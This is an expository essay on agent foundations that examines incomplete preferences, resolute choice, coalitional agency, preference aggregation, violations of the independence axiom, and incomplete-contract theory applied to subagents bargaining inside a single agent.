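Sticking to a plan is an old reply to money pumps. Petersen traces this strategy, called *resolute choice*, to McClennen (1990). A resolute agent picks the best plan at the start, assuming it will carry the plan out, and then does so even if it would later prefer something else. Because it never follows a plan that looked worse at the start, it avoids money pumps. Soares similarly suggested that agents with a suitable decision theory would keep to a deal without signing it.

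Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, rejects this solution. He argues that rationality requires complete preferences, and he relies on a principle called *Decision-Tree Separability*, which says that an agent's choice should depend only on what it can still reach. Once the agent holds the album, it can no longer keep the whole egg. If it has no preference between the album and the egg less a dollar, it may take either, so it can pay for something it could have had for free without violating separability. Gustafsson attributes the fault in such cases to the structure of the agent's preferences.

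Thornley's policy makes the agent refuse A− because of an option that is no longer available, which violates separability. The force of this objection depends on what the agent gives up by refusing. In Gustafsson's best-known example, someone prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. If they trade A for C and C for B, they will want to pay to trade back to A. A resolute agent that had planned to stop at B must turn down an offer it prefers. Thornley argues that an agent with a gap in its preferences never faces this problem, because its plan only settles choices where it has no preference.

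I would be easy to overstate how far the two positions conflict.

Gustafsson asks what rationality requires, while Thornley asks how capable artificial agents will behave. An agent that follows Thornley's policy avoids the loss whether or not separability is a sound principle. Still, the case for completeness matters, because Gustafsson notes that his arguments for the other axioms of expected utility theory (transitivity, independence and continuity) all rely on completeness.

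### Completing preferences bit by bit

Critics of the Caprice rule suspect that it merely delays the merger. Once an agent gives up A for B, it has to refuse A−, just as if it ranked B above A−. Each choice may add another constraint, until the agent behaves like a utility maximizer. Thornley concedes that the agent's preferences could become complete after it faces a wide enough range of options, but he thinks this might take a very long time or never happen.

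He also describes behaviour that seems to fit the Caprice rule but not any utility function. An agent swaps A for B, swaps B back for A, and then refuses to swap A for B+. If it regarded A and B as equally good, it would have accepted B+. But a maximizer that likes A best could have made the same choices, returning to A by a roundabout route, so one sequence of choices may not show that the agent's preferences are incomplete.

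Repeated choices reveal more about an agent's preferences than a single choice does. In the discussion of *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, Petersen considers an agent that chooses from A, A+ and B. It never takes A, but it sometimes takes B and sometimes A+, so it does not strictly prefer either of these to the other. If it also chooses freely between A and B, then B cannot be tied with both A and A+, for the same reason that no utility function fitted the pizza committee.

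Petersen calls the suspected process *trammelling*. In his answer, he distinguishes the plans an agent may choose from the one it does choose. He imagines a hungry and thirsty mule that cannot compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water. Once it starts walking towards the hay, anyone can predict where it will end up, but it was free to go either way when it set out. An agent that knows its possible futures likewise selects a complete plan at the start, and its later steps only carry out that plan.

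Wentworth replied that this "frontloads all the trammelling", because the agent picks a plan at time zero and from then on acts as though it had complete preferences. Petersen answered that the set of plans the agent was willing to choose has not shrunk. They are partly measuring different things, since Wentworth looks at what the agent does after it has chosen, which some utility function will often fit, and Petersen looks at everything it might have chosen. The difference matters to the subagents of a composite agent because each may still get the plan it prefers before the choice, but afterwards one of them is bound to a plan it would rather drop.

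Unforeseen options are harder for Petersen's view. Suppose an agent turns down A+ for B and then gets an unexpected offer of A. It does not rank A against B, but it has to keep B because A is worse than the A+ it gave up. Its past choice therefore restricts it where its preferences do not. Petersen proves that this cannot happen if the new choices involve only options the agent already knew about. For cases where new options appear, he sorts all the options into classes so that the agent can compare any two options within a class but none from different classes. At least one option from each class then remains open to arbitrary choice, however many decisions the agent faces.

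This bound assumes that comparability is transitive and that there are no chance events. Transitivity is a demanding requirement. If the agent could get the egg and the album together, it would prefer the pair to either item alone. It could then compare the pair with each item but still could not compare the egg with the album, so the options would not divide into separate classes. The same is true of Mira and of most agents that want more of two different goods. The bound therefore gives little assurance about an ordinary committee whose members agree on some options and disagree on others.

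Thornley acknowledges another weakness in the Caprice rule, which removes the pressure on an agent to complete its preferences but gives it no reason to keep them incomplete. An agent usually resists changes to its preferences because it would later make choices that it now dislikes. If it fills a gap in its preferences, however, it will only make choices to which it now has no objection.

### Whether honouring past choices is a commitment

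A commitment is a present act that constrains a future choice. By that definition, an agent that follows Thornley's policy commits itself whenever it turns something down, since giving up the egg today rules out accepting the egg minus a dollar tomorrow. A single agent with a genuine gap can easily keep this commitment. It doesn't prefer the forbidden option, so it has no reason to break the commitment and only needs to remember reliably what it has turned down.

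Suppose the collector and the sentimental member own the egg and know that they can swap it for the album, then swap the album for the egg and a dollar. Each would gain 1 from making both swaps. But once they had the album, the sentimental member would veto the second swap to avoid falling from 10 to 1. The collector foresees this and vetoes the first swap to avoid being left with the album and falling from 10 to 0. They keep the egg, a dominated result, even though both can see every offer in advance.

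The committee lacks a preference between the album and the egg with a dollar only because its members have strong, opposite preferences. A rule that settles the matter for the committee therefore overrides one member, who must somehow be made to accept it. Petersen says that his results do not rely on subagents, and that a group with incomplete preferences is not the same as a single agent that has them. Wentworth suspects that the two cases correspond, and that wherever a group's subagents would trade with one another, a single agent with the group's preferences would precommit. He had not worked out the mathematics, and Petersen doubted the correspondence because an agent that follows Petersen's rule has no better plan to commit to.

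A designer might build the Caprice rule into a composite agent, removing its members' vetoes. If the members had to adopt the rule themselves, the collector would have good reason to refuse. The rule allows the committee to finish with either the album or the egg and a dollar, choosing arbitrarily. If a fair coin decided, each member would expect 5.5, compared with the 10 that a veto guarantees the collector and 0 for the sentimental member. The two members have to agree on how to choose among the plans the rule leaves open before the collector gives up the veto.

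## The view that a coalition should adopt a procedure instead of a utility function

Before the collector gives up the veto, the committee needs a method for choosing among the plans that the Caprice rule leaves open. Ngo thinks subagents should bargain over this method of making the composite agent's decisions. The resulting agent need not be a utility maximizer.

### Goals as bargaining parties

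*Coalitional agency* begins with agents whose concepts change as they learn. Ngo's example is a medieval believer who wants above all to reach heaven and later concludes that neither souls nor heaven exist. The believer could drop the goal or adapt it, for instance by trying to avoid torture while alive. Keeping it unchanged would mean basing every decision on what would follow if God existed after all. Agents therefore face a trade-off between conserving their goals and *systematizing* them, which roughly means reorganizing them to be simpler and more coherent.

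Ngo models this trade-off as a negotiation. Each goal is a subagent that understands its situation, protects its own interests, and bargains with a higher-level goal of systematizing. Outside pressure affects each goal's bargaining position and how easily the goals can make binding agreements, but it does not dominate the agent's behaviour. The outcome depends heavily on history. A simple subagent may keep influence it secured early, even after others have become far more intelligent, much as childhood goals still shape what an adult does. A pure maximizer would emerge only if the goal of systematizing had overwhelming bargaining power.

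Ngo calls all this speculative. A broad worldview could plausibly understand its own situation and negotiate, but it is much harder to believe that a passing desire for a biscuit could.

### Alice, Bob and the cake

In 2025, Ngo discussed the standard account of what utility maximizers become when they merge, which rests on a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi. If the merged agent also maximizes expected utility and respects every preference its members share, its utility function must be a weighted sum of theirs. Ngo applied this to Alice and Bob, who each have utility proportional to the amount of cake they get.

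Suppose there are ten cakes and Alice gets *a* of them. If her weight is *v* and Bob's is *w*, the merged agent's utility is *va* + *w*(10 − *a*), which equals 10*w* + (*v* − *w*)*a*. Only the sign of *v* − *w* matters, so Alice and Bob can form just three kinds of agent.

| Weights | What the merged agent does |
|---|---|
| Alice's is larger | Gives Alice all ten cakes |
| Bob's is larger | Gives Bob all ten cakes |
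| Equal | Regards every division as equally good |

Alice and Bob would each reject the agent that favours the other. The indifferent agent might divide the cakes evenly, but the smallest incentive would make it give all ten to either Alice or Bob.

They could toss a coin to decide whose agent to build, which gives each an expected five cakes. However, an expected utility maximizer can never prefer a coin toss to each of its possible outcomes, because the toss's expected utility is the average of their utilities. This is true even of an agent that likes risk. An agent whose utility is the square of its money prefers an even chance of $0 or $2 to a certain $1, but it would still rather have $2 for certain.

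The toss also has to bind the loser. Once Bob has lost, he gains nothing by keeping the agreement and may gain something by breaking it. He is in the same position as John when the anchovy offer arrives. According to Ngo, the problem is that nothing in the merged agent separately protects each party's interests. Alice and Bob might both want the merged agent to value fairness between them, but a weighted sum of their two utilities cannot include that extra value.

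One commenter replied that Ngo had not taken linear utility seriously. If Alice cares only about her expected number of cakes, she should welcome a lopsided deal that raises this number. Suppose Alice and Bob could each get five cakes alone, and each is equally likely to be the one who takes fewer resources to supply. A merged agent that supplies only that person might produce eleven cakes with the same total resources. Alice and Bob would then each expect 5.5 cakes, although one of them will get none.

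The commenter added that the problem disappears if each extra cake matters less than the one before. If utility is the square root of the number of cakes, equal weights give each person five cakes and a total utility of 4.47, compared with 3.16 if one person gets everything. Doubling Alice's weight gives her eight cakes and Bob two. They can reach any division by bargaining over the weights.

Ngo accepted these points and said his real concern was bargaining that is slightly less than ideal. Alice and Bob have a reason to misrepresent how hard it is to supply them. Whoever learns that no cake is coming has a reason to defect. An ally of Alice might also offer the coalition cheap pies on condition that she eats them, which could divert Bob's resources to her. If Alice and Bob know each other's utilities and how hard each is to supply, misrepresentation is no longer a worry, but the incentive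 to defect is as strong as before. The cake example therefore shows that a weighted sum can leave someone with nothing to lose by breaking the deal, not that it is always a bad deal.

### Procedures that members have a reason to follow

Ngo looks for *incentive-compatible* procedures, meaning ones that each subagent does best by following, because subagents may not know one another's utilities. Often Alice can only find out what Bob wants by asking him, and he can lie. Ngo's main example is "I cut, you choose", which doesn't require either of them to reveal their utilities or verify the other's. Alice cuts a cake in two and Bob takes the piece he prefers. If Alice values the two pieces equally, she gets half of the cake's value to her whichever piece Bob takes, and Bob gets at least half of its value to him.

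If Alice does know Bob's tastes, she can do better. Suppose half the cake is chocolate and half is vanilla, Bob cares only about chocolate, and Alice likes both equally. She can put 51% of the chocolate in one piece and everything else in the other. Bob takes the first piece, and Alice gets almost three quarters of the cake. Both still gain by taking part, but Alice no longer cuts the cake into pieces she considers equal.

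Ngo lists several other simple procedures:

- each subagent is solely responsible for one type of decision
- a random draw picks a subagent for each decision
- the subagents vote between two options
- one subagent chooses which other subagent to delegate to
- the coalition uses different mechanisms for different types of decision

Some of these procedures fail the test that Ngo applies to the coin toss. If a random draw decides who chooses, the winner has no reason to lie about what it wants, but a subagent that loses may have the same reason to renege as Bob. A procedure can thus give subagents a reason to be honest without giving them a reason to accept the result. Cutting and choosing does better, because if Alice has cut the cake equally, she doesn't mind which piece she gets. But something still has to stop her from taking both pieces.

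Ngo also claims that procedures have the advantage of extending to problems nobody has thought of. To bargain over outcomes, the subagents would have to agree on what to do in every possible situation, which is hopeless in practice. A division of responsibilities or a voting rule still works when something unexpected comes up. Ngo thinks standard solutions from bargaining theory should apply to the choice of procedure too, though he knows of little work on the question. He compares four forms a merged agent could take.

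| Form | Advantages | Disadvantages |
|---|---|---|
| Full policy, with an action for every situation | Reaches the Pareto frontier | Does not extend to new problems |
| Expected utility maximizer | Obeys the axioms of expected utility | Inflexible, and gives the members no way to build it |
| Decision procedure | Flexible, and the members can build it | Breaks down if members act strategically, and is hard to reason about |
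| Incentive-compatible procedure | Flexible, buildable and stable when members act strategically | Hard to design or reason about |

Ngo admits that procedures can be wasteful. In a marriage where each partner handles certain decisions, their choices will sometimes clash. They could avoid this by putting one partner in charge of everything, on condition that the other's wishes count equally. But once in charge, that partner would have little incentive to respect the condition. Ngo expects both partners to keep some power and put up with the inefficiency, and he thinks countries accept the drawbacks of democracy for the same reason.

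Procedures are hard to reason about because they do not have beliefs or goals of their own. Ngo tentatively suggests building them from parts that play similar roles. Subagents would bet on a prediction market, whose prices would serve as the coalition's beliefs, and bid in auctions for the right to carry out plans. They would choose values by random ballot, a method that Newberry and Ord proposed for a model of moral decision-making, in which each option wins with a probability equal to its share of the votes. Suppose two subagents have half the votes each, and each gives its own favourite a utility of 1, the other's favourite 0 and a compromise 0.8. Each expects 0.5 if both vote for their favourites, and gets 0.8 if both vote for the compromise. But if one votes for the compromise, the other can expect 0.9 by voting for its own favourite. Random ballot therefore gives the subagents a reason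 to make deals but doesn't enforce them. Ngo also notes that it rewards subagents for starting with extreme positions to win bigger concessions.

A critic called the emphasis on incentive compatibility empty, because any mechanism can be made incentive-compatible by building the participants' own strategies into it (a standard result called the revelation principle). If Bob would have exaggerated his needs, the new mechanism takes his truthful report and applies the same exaggeration. The critic would instead judge how far a group counts as a single agent by how much it loses to internal friction. This objection weakens incentive compatibility as a definition of a coalition, but it has less force against Ngo's practical point, because the new mechanism's designer has to know how Bob would have lied, and Bob still has to accept the outcome.

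### Fairness and the independence axiom

The independence axiom implies that a coin toss between two prizes can never be better than both of them. Suppose an agent likes X at least as much as Y. Under independence, mixing each of them equally with X cannot change their order. The first mixture is X for certain and the second is an even chance of X or Y, so X must be at least as good as the toss. *On The Independence Axiom* calls the other three standard axioms relatively uncontroversial, though Thornley and Petersen both defend agents that violate completeness.

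Scott Garrabrant, another researcher on the foundations of agency, rejects independence because it prevents a coalition from caring about fairness. In his example, a married couple must choose where to live. Alice prefers Atlanta and Bob prefers Boston, but Bob's preference is stronger, so they would choose Boston. Then Bob learns that he has an 80% chance of a job in California. He would like living there far more than in either city, and Alice likes California about as much as Boston. They agree to move there if he gets the job. If he doesn't, they will move to Atlanta, because the plan as a whole already favors Bob so much.

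Garrabrant's rule takes the geometric mean of the members' expected utilities. With two equally weighted members, this amounts to comparing the products of their expected utilities. The utilities below fit his story.

| Plan | Alice's expected utility | Bob's expected utility | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlanta | 4 | 2 | 6 | 8 |
| Boston | 2 | 6 | 8 | 12 |
| California if possible, otherwise Atlanta | 2.4 | 8.4 | 10.8 | 20.16 |
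| California if possible, otherwise Boston | 2 | 9.2 | 11.2 | 18.4 |

The sum is higher for Boston in both comparisons. The product is higher for Boston when the couple choose between the two cities, but higher for Atlanta when California is also possible, which violates independence. The product rule can also rank a coin toss above either of its outcomes. If Alice and Bob must decide who gets a cake that they cannot cut, giving it to either makes the product zero, while a toss gives each an expected half. Doubling all of Alice's utilities would double every product and leave the ranking unchanged, so the rule avoids Wentworth's objection to adding utilities. However, the ranking now depends on the choice of zero point.

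The violation seems to make the couple exploitable. Once the job has fallen through, a stranger could offer to switch their move from Atlanta to Boston for a penny. If they compared only those two cities, they would again prefer Boston, so they ought to pay. Garrabrant replies that they will refuse, because they are following a plan that balanced Bob's loss here against his gain if he had got the job. Like Thornley's agent, the couple let unavailable options affect their choice. But Thornley's agent has no preference for the option it must refuse, whereas Bob would gain 4 by moving to Boston. Garrabrant explains why the couple might want to keep to the plan, but Bob still needs a reason of his own to do so.

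One objector suggested that Bob could compensate Alice for moving to Boston, which might leave both better off. Garrabrant agrees that the couple should maximize the sum of their utilities if they can transfer utility at a fixed rate. He chose where to live as his example because the decision is so important that such compensation might be impossible.

Another objection is that the couple do not violate independence, because "Atlanta after a lost job" and "Atlanta" are different outcomes. Salamon (2024), in *Is “VNM-agent” one of several options*, considers a similar reply, that the couple care about a fair process, but finds it more natural to say that they violate the axiom. Redescribing the outcomes can always rescue independence, but the axiom is then of little use for predicting what the couple will do. Salamon also suggests a practical reason to violate it, since a mind made of many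 small agents may hold together only if it treats them fairly.

### A leader chosen at random

A critic of coalitional agency expects well-designed agents to outgrow their coalitions. He points to the Portuguese man o' war, a colony of small organisms that can't survive alone and that work together so well that a casual observer takes the colony for a single jellyfish. He thinks optimization will likewise turn most subagents into parts of a larger machine. Even a coalition that bargains fairly could collapse, because its members might pick a leader at random and let that leader maximize its own utility from then on.

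Ngo answers that a random leader is very far from the Pareto frontier. This depends on the members' utilities. If Alice and Bob's utility is the square root of their number of cakes, a random leader who takes all ten gives each an expected utility of 1.58, while an even split gives each 2.24. With linear utility, as in Ngo's example, a random leader gives each an expected five cakes, the same as an even split, and is on the frontier.

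In some cases a random leader is the best option. One AI might want at least 60% of the universe turned into paperclips and another at least 60% turned into staples, with neither caring about anything else. A merged agent that adds their utilities with equal weights will pursue whichever goal is even slightly more likely to succeed, so the AI with the other goal will refuse to join. An even split of the universe satisfies neither. They can instead toss a coin they both trust and build an agent that maximizes the winner's utility.

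Choosing a leader at random therefore works poorly when the members could share or compromise, and reasonably well when they can't. But when sharing is best, maximizing a weighted sum can often produce it too, as it does with the square roots. Ngo's reply counts against random leaders, but it doesn't show that procedures are better than merging.

Ngo concedes that coalitions, like democracies, are unstable and sometimes fall under one ruler. He argues that democracies are nonetheless more stable in the long term than dictatorships, because countries that become dictatorships tend to fall behind others. Another participant doubted this because democracies have been dominant only since about the eighteenth century. Ngo also accepts that coalitions and ideal maximizers would become alike as planning approached perfection. Short of that, he thinks an agent benefits from a subagent that can object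 to a clever plan on the grounds that such plans usually fail, even if the subagent can't find the flaw.

The comparison is incomplete because nobody has worked out what keeps either kind of agent intact. Salamon tentatively offers economies as an alternative to utility maximizers. People who care about an event spend money preparing for it, and so have less influence if it does not happen. Adding a chance of the event therefore changes what the economy pursues even if the event does not happen, which again violates independence. Yet economies become more capable over time. Salamon knows of no mathematics that explains how an economy could protect itself against invaders, thieves or people who want to capture its central bank, or how a utility maximizer would stop new goals from taking over parts of its processor. If neither explanation exists, the risk of a takeover from within is not an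 objection to coalitions in particular.

### When subagents gain by joining

In the pooling model of Lee and colleagues, a member's welfare from an outcome is the logarithm of the probability that the member assigns to it. In the following example, A and B have the same favourite among three outcomes but disagree about the other two. They have equal weights, so the pool multiplies their two probabilities for each outcome, takes the square root and rescales the results to sum to 1.

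| Distribution | Shared favourite | A's second choice | B's second choice | Expected welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A alone | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.01 | −0.358 for A |
| B alone | 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.09 | −0.358 for B |
| Pooled with equal weights | 0.938 | 0.031 | 0.031 | −0.318 for each |
| Averaged | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 | −0.445 for each |

Pooling the distributions this way shifts probability towards the shared favourite, and both members gain. Averaging them is equivalent to picking A or B at random and using that member's distribution, and here it makes both worse off. Lee and colleagues prove that averaging can never benefit one member without harming another, however many outcomes there are. This seems to strongly support Ngo's reply about random leaders.

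The support is limited because their agents do not maximize. A alone reaches its favourite outcome only 90% of the time. If A could choose its favourite, its welfare would be −0.105, higher than in any coalition. The pooled distribution also comes from a weighted sum of the members' utilities, which the model then converts into probabilities. The theorems therefore concern when an agent benefits from joining a composite agent of this kind, and do not show that a coalition should prefer a procedure to a weighted sum.

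Lee and colleagues show that, for some groups of agents, a coalition leaves at least one member worse off whatever positive weights it assigns them. When a composite does benefit all its members, a slightly different composite can too, if its members are suitably adjusted. But splitting an agent into near-copies of itself does not produce a coalition that benefits every copy.

Ngo wants a theory that applies equally to people, companies and countries, so that the members of a coalition can be coalitions themselves. In the model, replacing a member with subagents that combine to give the same distribution leaves the larger composite unchanged. But an agent can gain by joining a coalition while one of its own subagents loses, much as a firm might profit from a joint venture that harms its sales department. The firm's consent would then not give the department a reason to cooperate.

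## Contracts that cannot cover every case, and the hold-up problem

John and David could write a contract for every case because they knew which pizzas anyone might offer them. Few agreements can be this thorough, which is one of Ngo's reasons for bargaining over procedures instead of outcomes. An *incomplete contract* leaves some relevant situations open, and even a perfect enforcer can only enforce the terms the parties agreed on. A subagent that expects to do badly in the situations left open may therefore refuse to do something that would benefit everyone.

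### Why contracts have gaps

Tirole (1999), in *Incomplete Contracts*, lists three common explanations for why contracts are incomplete, one of which is that the parties cannot foresee or describe what will happen. For instance, a research laboratory cannot specify an invention before making it.

Another reason contracts leave cases out is the cost of writing them. Grossman and Hart (1986), in *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership*, imagine a power station that buys coal from the mine next door. Coal can contain many impurities, and a contract with a rule for each would be extremely long. Once the coal arrives, the two firms may find that the problem is high ash content, which they can easily negotiate about.

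Finally, a court may be unable to check whether someone has kept a term. Two business partners may both know that one of them has been lazy, while a judge can see only that the business did badly. Economists call such a fact *observable but not verifiable*.

Kornhauser and MacLeod (2010) explain in *Contracts between Legal Persons* that a court hearing a dispute must decide what the parties owe each other even if their contract has no term for the situation. If the parties stay out of court, whoever controls the property in question decides. In another of Grossman and Hart's examples, a publisher orders a fixed number of copies from a printer and later wants more. The contract doesn't cover a second print run, so the printer, who owns the press, decides whether there will be one. The right to decide whatever a contract leaves open is a *residual control right*. For Grossman and Hart, owning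 something means holding the residual control rights over it.

### An investment that A does not make

Suppose A is a person's wish to live abroad and B is the same person's wish for a promotion. A can give up its free evenings, which are worth 4 to A, to learn Portuguese. The person could then run their company's Lisbon office, which would be worth 6 to A and B together, but only if B does the work needed to get the job. How A and B share the 6 depends on how the person divides their time in Lisbon between overtime and enjoying the city.

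They cannot settle this in advance, because they don't know which jobs will come up or what those jobs will involve. So they negotiate after A has learned Portuguese. By then A's cost is *sunk*, meaning A cannot get it back. If the talks fail, both get nothing, so an even split seems reasonable. A would receive 3 after spending 4. It foresees this and does not learn Portuguese, and the pair lose a surplus of 2.

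Economists call this *hold-up*, where one party uses the other's sunk investment to demand better terms. It hurts B too, since B ends up with nothing. B would willingly promise A 5 in advance and keep 1, but once A knows Portuguese, B can insist on keeping 3. Sharing the cost in advance doesn't work either if the payment can't be made to depend on whether A studies. If B gives A 2, A keeps 2 by doing nothing but ends up with only 1 by studying.

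Now suppose A controls the person's holidays. If A knows Portuguese, it can get 4 from trips to Brazil without B's help. Moving to Lisbon would still be worth 6 in total, so A and B have only the extra 2 to bargain over. A gets 4 plus half of that, or 5.

| If A learns Portuguese | A's payoff if talks fail | A's share of the 6 | B's share of the 6 | A's gain after costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B can block every use of it | 0 | 3 | 3 | −1 |
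| A controls the holidays | 4 | 5 | 1 | 1 |

A now invests, and B gains 1 by letting A control the holidays. The trips to Brazil never have to happen, because their value lies in what A could do if the talks failed.

Grossman and Hart derive a general version of this result. When the parties split the gains from a deal evenly, an investor's incentive is the average of what the investment is worth to it without a deal and what it adds with one. For A, this is the average of 0 and 6, or 3, without the control right, and the average of 4 and 6, or 5, with it. A will therefore invest if the right secures it more than 2 without a deal. However, that payoff must depend on the investment. If A could get 4 from its holidays without knowing Portuguese, it would keep 4 by doing nothing and end up with 1 by studying.

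The result also depends on how A and B bargain. In some cases, Tirole uses a rule under which an alternative matters only if it is better than an even split. Under that rule, A would get exactly 4 and only recover its cost, so the holidays would have to be worth slightly more for A to have a reason to study.

### Who should hold the right to decide

Giving a right to one party means taking it from another, who may then invest less. Grossman and Hart compare two firms that stay separate with two that come under one manager's control. If each manager cares mainly about decisions in their own firm, the firms should stay separate. If one manager hardly cares about the decisions the contract leaves open, the other should make them all.

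Joint control can do worse than separate control because the manager in charge cannot make a binding promise to intervene in the other firm only when this helps both. Such a promise would have to limit the use of residual control rights, which cover decisions that nobody could specify in advance. Ngo's married couple would face the same difficulty if they put one partner in charge.

Hart and Moore (1990), in *Property Rights and the Nature of the Firm*, define ownership as only the power to exclude others from an asset. In their example, a chef and a skipper can provide luxury cruises on a yacht for a rich customer. The chef can spend 100 on learning a cuisine that adds 240 to the value of the cruise. The skipper can spend 100 on learning about the local islands, which adds another 240. Nobody else would pay for these cruises. Whoever invests must share the resulting 240 equally with the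 customer and, if someone other than the investor or the customer owns the yacht, with the owner too.

| Owner of the yacht | Chef's return | Skipper's return | Who invests | Total gain after costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skipper | 80 | 120 | Skipper | 140 |
| Chef | 120 | 80 | Chef | 140 |
| Customer | 120 | 120 | Both | 280 |

The customer should own the yacht even though the customer has no investment to make. The chef and the skipper need the customer's agreement anyway, so if the customer owns the yacht, each of them has only one person to bargain with.

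Similar reasoning favours a single owner for assets that are useless apart. In another version of the example, other customers can use the yacht too, and the original customer can also make an investment worth 240. If the chef owned the galley and the skipper owned the hull, the chef and the skipper would each get 120 from their own investments and the customer would get 80. If the chef owned both, the chef would get 240, and the skipper and the customer would get 120 each. The chef and the customer would then have more reason to invest, and the skipper's incentive would be unchanged.

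More control does not always lead to better investments, though. Hart and Holmstrom (2002) mention later models in which taking assets away from someone improves their incentives. Tirole describes a researcher who develops a less valuable technology because other buyers could use it too, which strengthens the researcher's bargaining position. A could do the same with its Portuguese. Suppose business Portuguese is worth 6 in Lisbon and nothing on holiday, while conversational Portuguese is worth 5 in Lisbon and 4 on holiday. If both cost the same to learn, A will choose the conversational kind, which brings A 4.5 instead of 3 but leaves the pair with 5 instead of 6.

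### A contract about payoffs

The hold-up argument assumes that A cannot describe the jobs that may come up, yet can predict precisely how much it will get from them. These two assumptions are hard to reconcile. Maskin and Tirole (1999) argue in *Unforeseen Contingencies and Incomplete Contracts* that parties who can predict their payoffs can often do without descriptions. The parties can write a contract about payoffs and fill in the physical details when the time comes.

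In the simplest version, a seller will supply a good that nobody can describe yet. The seller later describes a good, and the buyer either takes it at a price fixed in advance or rejects it and pays nothing. A and B could adopt a similar contract without mentioning Lisbon in it. Once A has learned Portuguese, it proposes a job. B either accepts and lets A have 5 of the 6, or refuses, and they drop the matter permanently. B accepts because 1 is better than nothing. A can therefore count on getting 5, so it studies without needing any control over the holidays.

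In more complicated cases, the parties have to report which options are available and what each is worth to them. Maskin and Tirole let one party make the report and the other challenge it. Suppose A claims that an option is worth 3 when it is worth 5 to A. B can challenge the claim by offering A a choice between the option and a payment of 4. If A takes the option, it reveals that the option is worth more than the 3 it claimed. Large fines deter both false reports and unfounded challenges. With a small addition to the procedure, the parties only have to describe the one action they will take, because each knows what would follow if they disagreed.

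Such a contract cannot distinguish between situations in which the parties have the same preferences about what to do next. Maskin and Tirole give the example of a worker whose product comes out blue if he works and red if he shirks, though nobody cares about the colour. If the parties had foreseen this, they could have tied his pay to the colour; otherwise they would have to tie it to quality, which depends partly on luck. Tirole adds that the parties cannot reliably draw out information about past services that no longer affect anyone's payoffs. This seriously limits subagents that exchange favours, because once A has given up a weekend and B has its finished report, the sacrifice may no longer affect what either wants.

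### Renegotiation and the cost of thinking

B can get around the contract that gives A 5 by turning down the proposed job, as if Portuguese had proved useless. The Lisbon job is still worth 6, so both would gain by breaking their agreement to drop the matter. If they renegotiate and split the 6 evenly, B gets 3 instead of 1. A foresees this, so it does not study.

Tirole analyses a similar case, in which a researcher makes an invention that nobody could describe in advance. If the parties can renegotiate, no contract can give the researcher more than half of the invention's value, the same share the researcher would get by bargaining without a contract. He also reports a result by the economist Ilya Segal about a buyer and a seller who will want to trade one of many possible goods but do not yet know which. A contract can achieve the ideal outcome if they cannot renegotiate, but if they can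 and the number of possible goods is large, it is hardly better than no contract.

Maskin and Tirole doubt that fully rational parties would let renegotiation spoil their plans. The parties could register their contract publicly and agree that whoever reports a secret second contract collects a large fine from the other. Each would then have a reason to report any such contract. In a dialogue Tirole wrote about the dispute, a defender of incomplete contracts replies that a court would hardly forbid a trade that benefits everyone, and might be unable to tell such a trade apart from a useful one that nobody had foreseen.

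Random fines offer another solution if the parties dislike risk. For example, someone who makes an unfounded challenge might have to toss a coin with the other party for a very large sum. This severely punishes a challenger who dislikes risk, but the toss is worth nothing to a recipient who is indifferent to risk, so the recipient has no reason to make a justified challenge fail. Maskin and Tirole prove that with such fines, under certain conditions, neither renegotiation nor the inability to describe the future limits what the parties can achieve, but the fines may have to be enormous.

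Maskin and Tirole accept that real contracts are incomplete and that real parties renegotiate. They think a satisfactory explanation will probably have to assume less than full rationality. Bolton and Faure-Grimaud (2009), in *Satisficing Contracts*, take up this suggestion with a model in which thinking takes time. Two parties are considering a joint venture. The venture is equally likely to lead to a known payoff or to a choice between a safe action and a risky one whose value they have not yet worked out. In each round of thought, they have some chance of working it out.

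Suppose this chance is one half and each round of delay reduces the value of a payoff by 10%. Thinking until they have the answer then reduces its value by about 9% on average. If they do this before starting, they delay the whole venture, but if they wait, they lose time only when the difficult choice comes up.

The parties may therefore sign at once and give one of them the right to decide later. They may do this even for cases they can foresee, describe and enforce, if those cases are unlikely, distant or unimportant. Bolton and Faure-Grimaud find that the right to decide tends to go to the more cautious party, who is then willing to sign sooner. They also find that parties with more conflicting goals write more complete contracts, partly because each fears how the other would use that right. By the same logic, subagents with similar goals could leave most decisions open, while the collector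 and the sentimental member would want to agree in advance on what happens to the egg.

Parties may also leave a gap because a clause that reduces arguments if one event occurs can make negotiation harder if another does. In *More is Less*, Halonen-Akatwijuka and Hart argue that this happens because people treat the terms of a contract as reference points. Suppose A and B agree that A will get three days off for every weekend it gives up to finish a report. Then an urgent job takes up two evenings. A may demand a day and a half, on the grounds that two evenings are half a weekend, while B may insist that evenings are worth less. Without the clause, they might have agreed on a day. Halonen-Akatwijuka and Hart show that if the parties agree on what a reasonable division is, a contract with a gap can be strictly better than one that covers the event. This explanation applies even if the parties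 can foresee and describe every event.

### From firms to subagents

Each element of the theory has a rough counterpart inside a person.

| Element | Between firms | Between A and B |
|---|---|---|
| Sunk investment | A supplier's training for one customer's needs | The evenings that A spent on Portuguese |
| Asset | A printing press or a list of clients | The person's holidays or savings |
| Unverifiable fact | How hard a manager worked | Whether B really tried to get the Lisbon job |
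| Right to decide the unforeseen case | Ownership of the asset | A's control over how to spend the holidays |

The parallel between subagents and contracting parties is least exact for unverifiable facts. A and B share a memory, so B may find it harder to hide its laziness from A than a business partner would. But A also needs something that can act on this knowledge. Kornhauser and MacLeod point out that two divisions of General Motors, such as Chevrolet and Pontiac, cannot sue each other unless they are separate legal persons. The company has to settle their disputes itself. Subagents may have no equivalent of the company's management.

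Hart and Moore assume that something enforces the parties' agreement about who controls what. Inside a person, however, B may cancel A's holiday as soon as a deadline approaches. If A's control holds with probability *p*, and A otherwise gets an even split, its expected share is 5*p* + 3(1 − *p*), or 3 + 2*p*. A will study only if *p* is above one half. So a control right still needs an enforcer, though it may make enforcement easier, because checking who chose the holiday is simpler than checking whether B gave A a fair share of everything gained from learning Portuguese.

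The theory also assumes considerable foresight. A refuses to study because it predicts how the later bargaining will go. A subagent that could not predict this might study anyway and then lose out in the bargaining, so hold-up would hurt it without reducing investment. Maskin and Tirole's contracts require even more, since the parties have to understand a system of reports, challenges and fines. The fines are a further obstacle, because a subagent such as a wish to live abroad has no money to pay them. A and B could compensate each other with free time, but it is limited, and dividing it may not let them share the 6 in every proportion, the way firms can with money.

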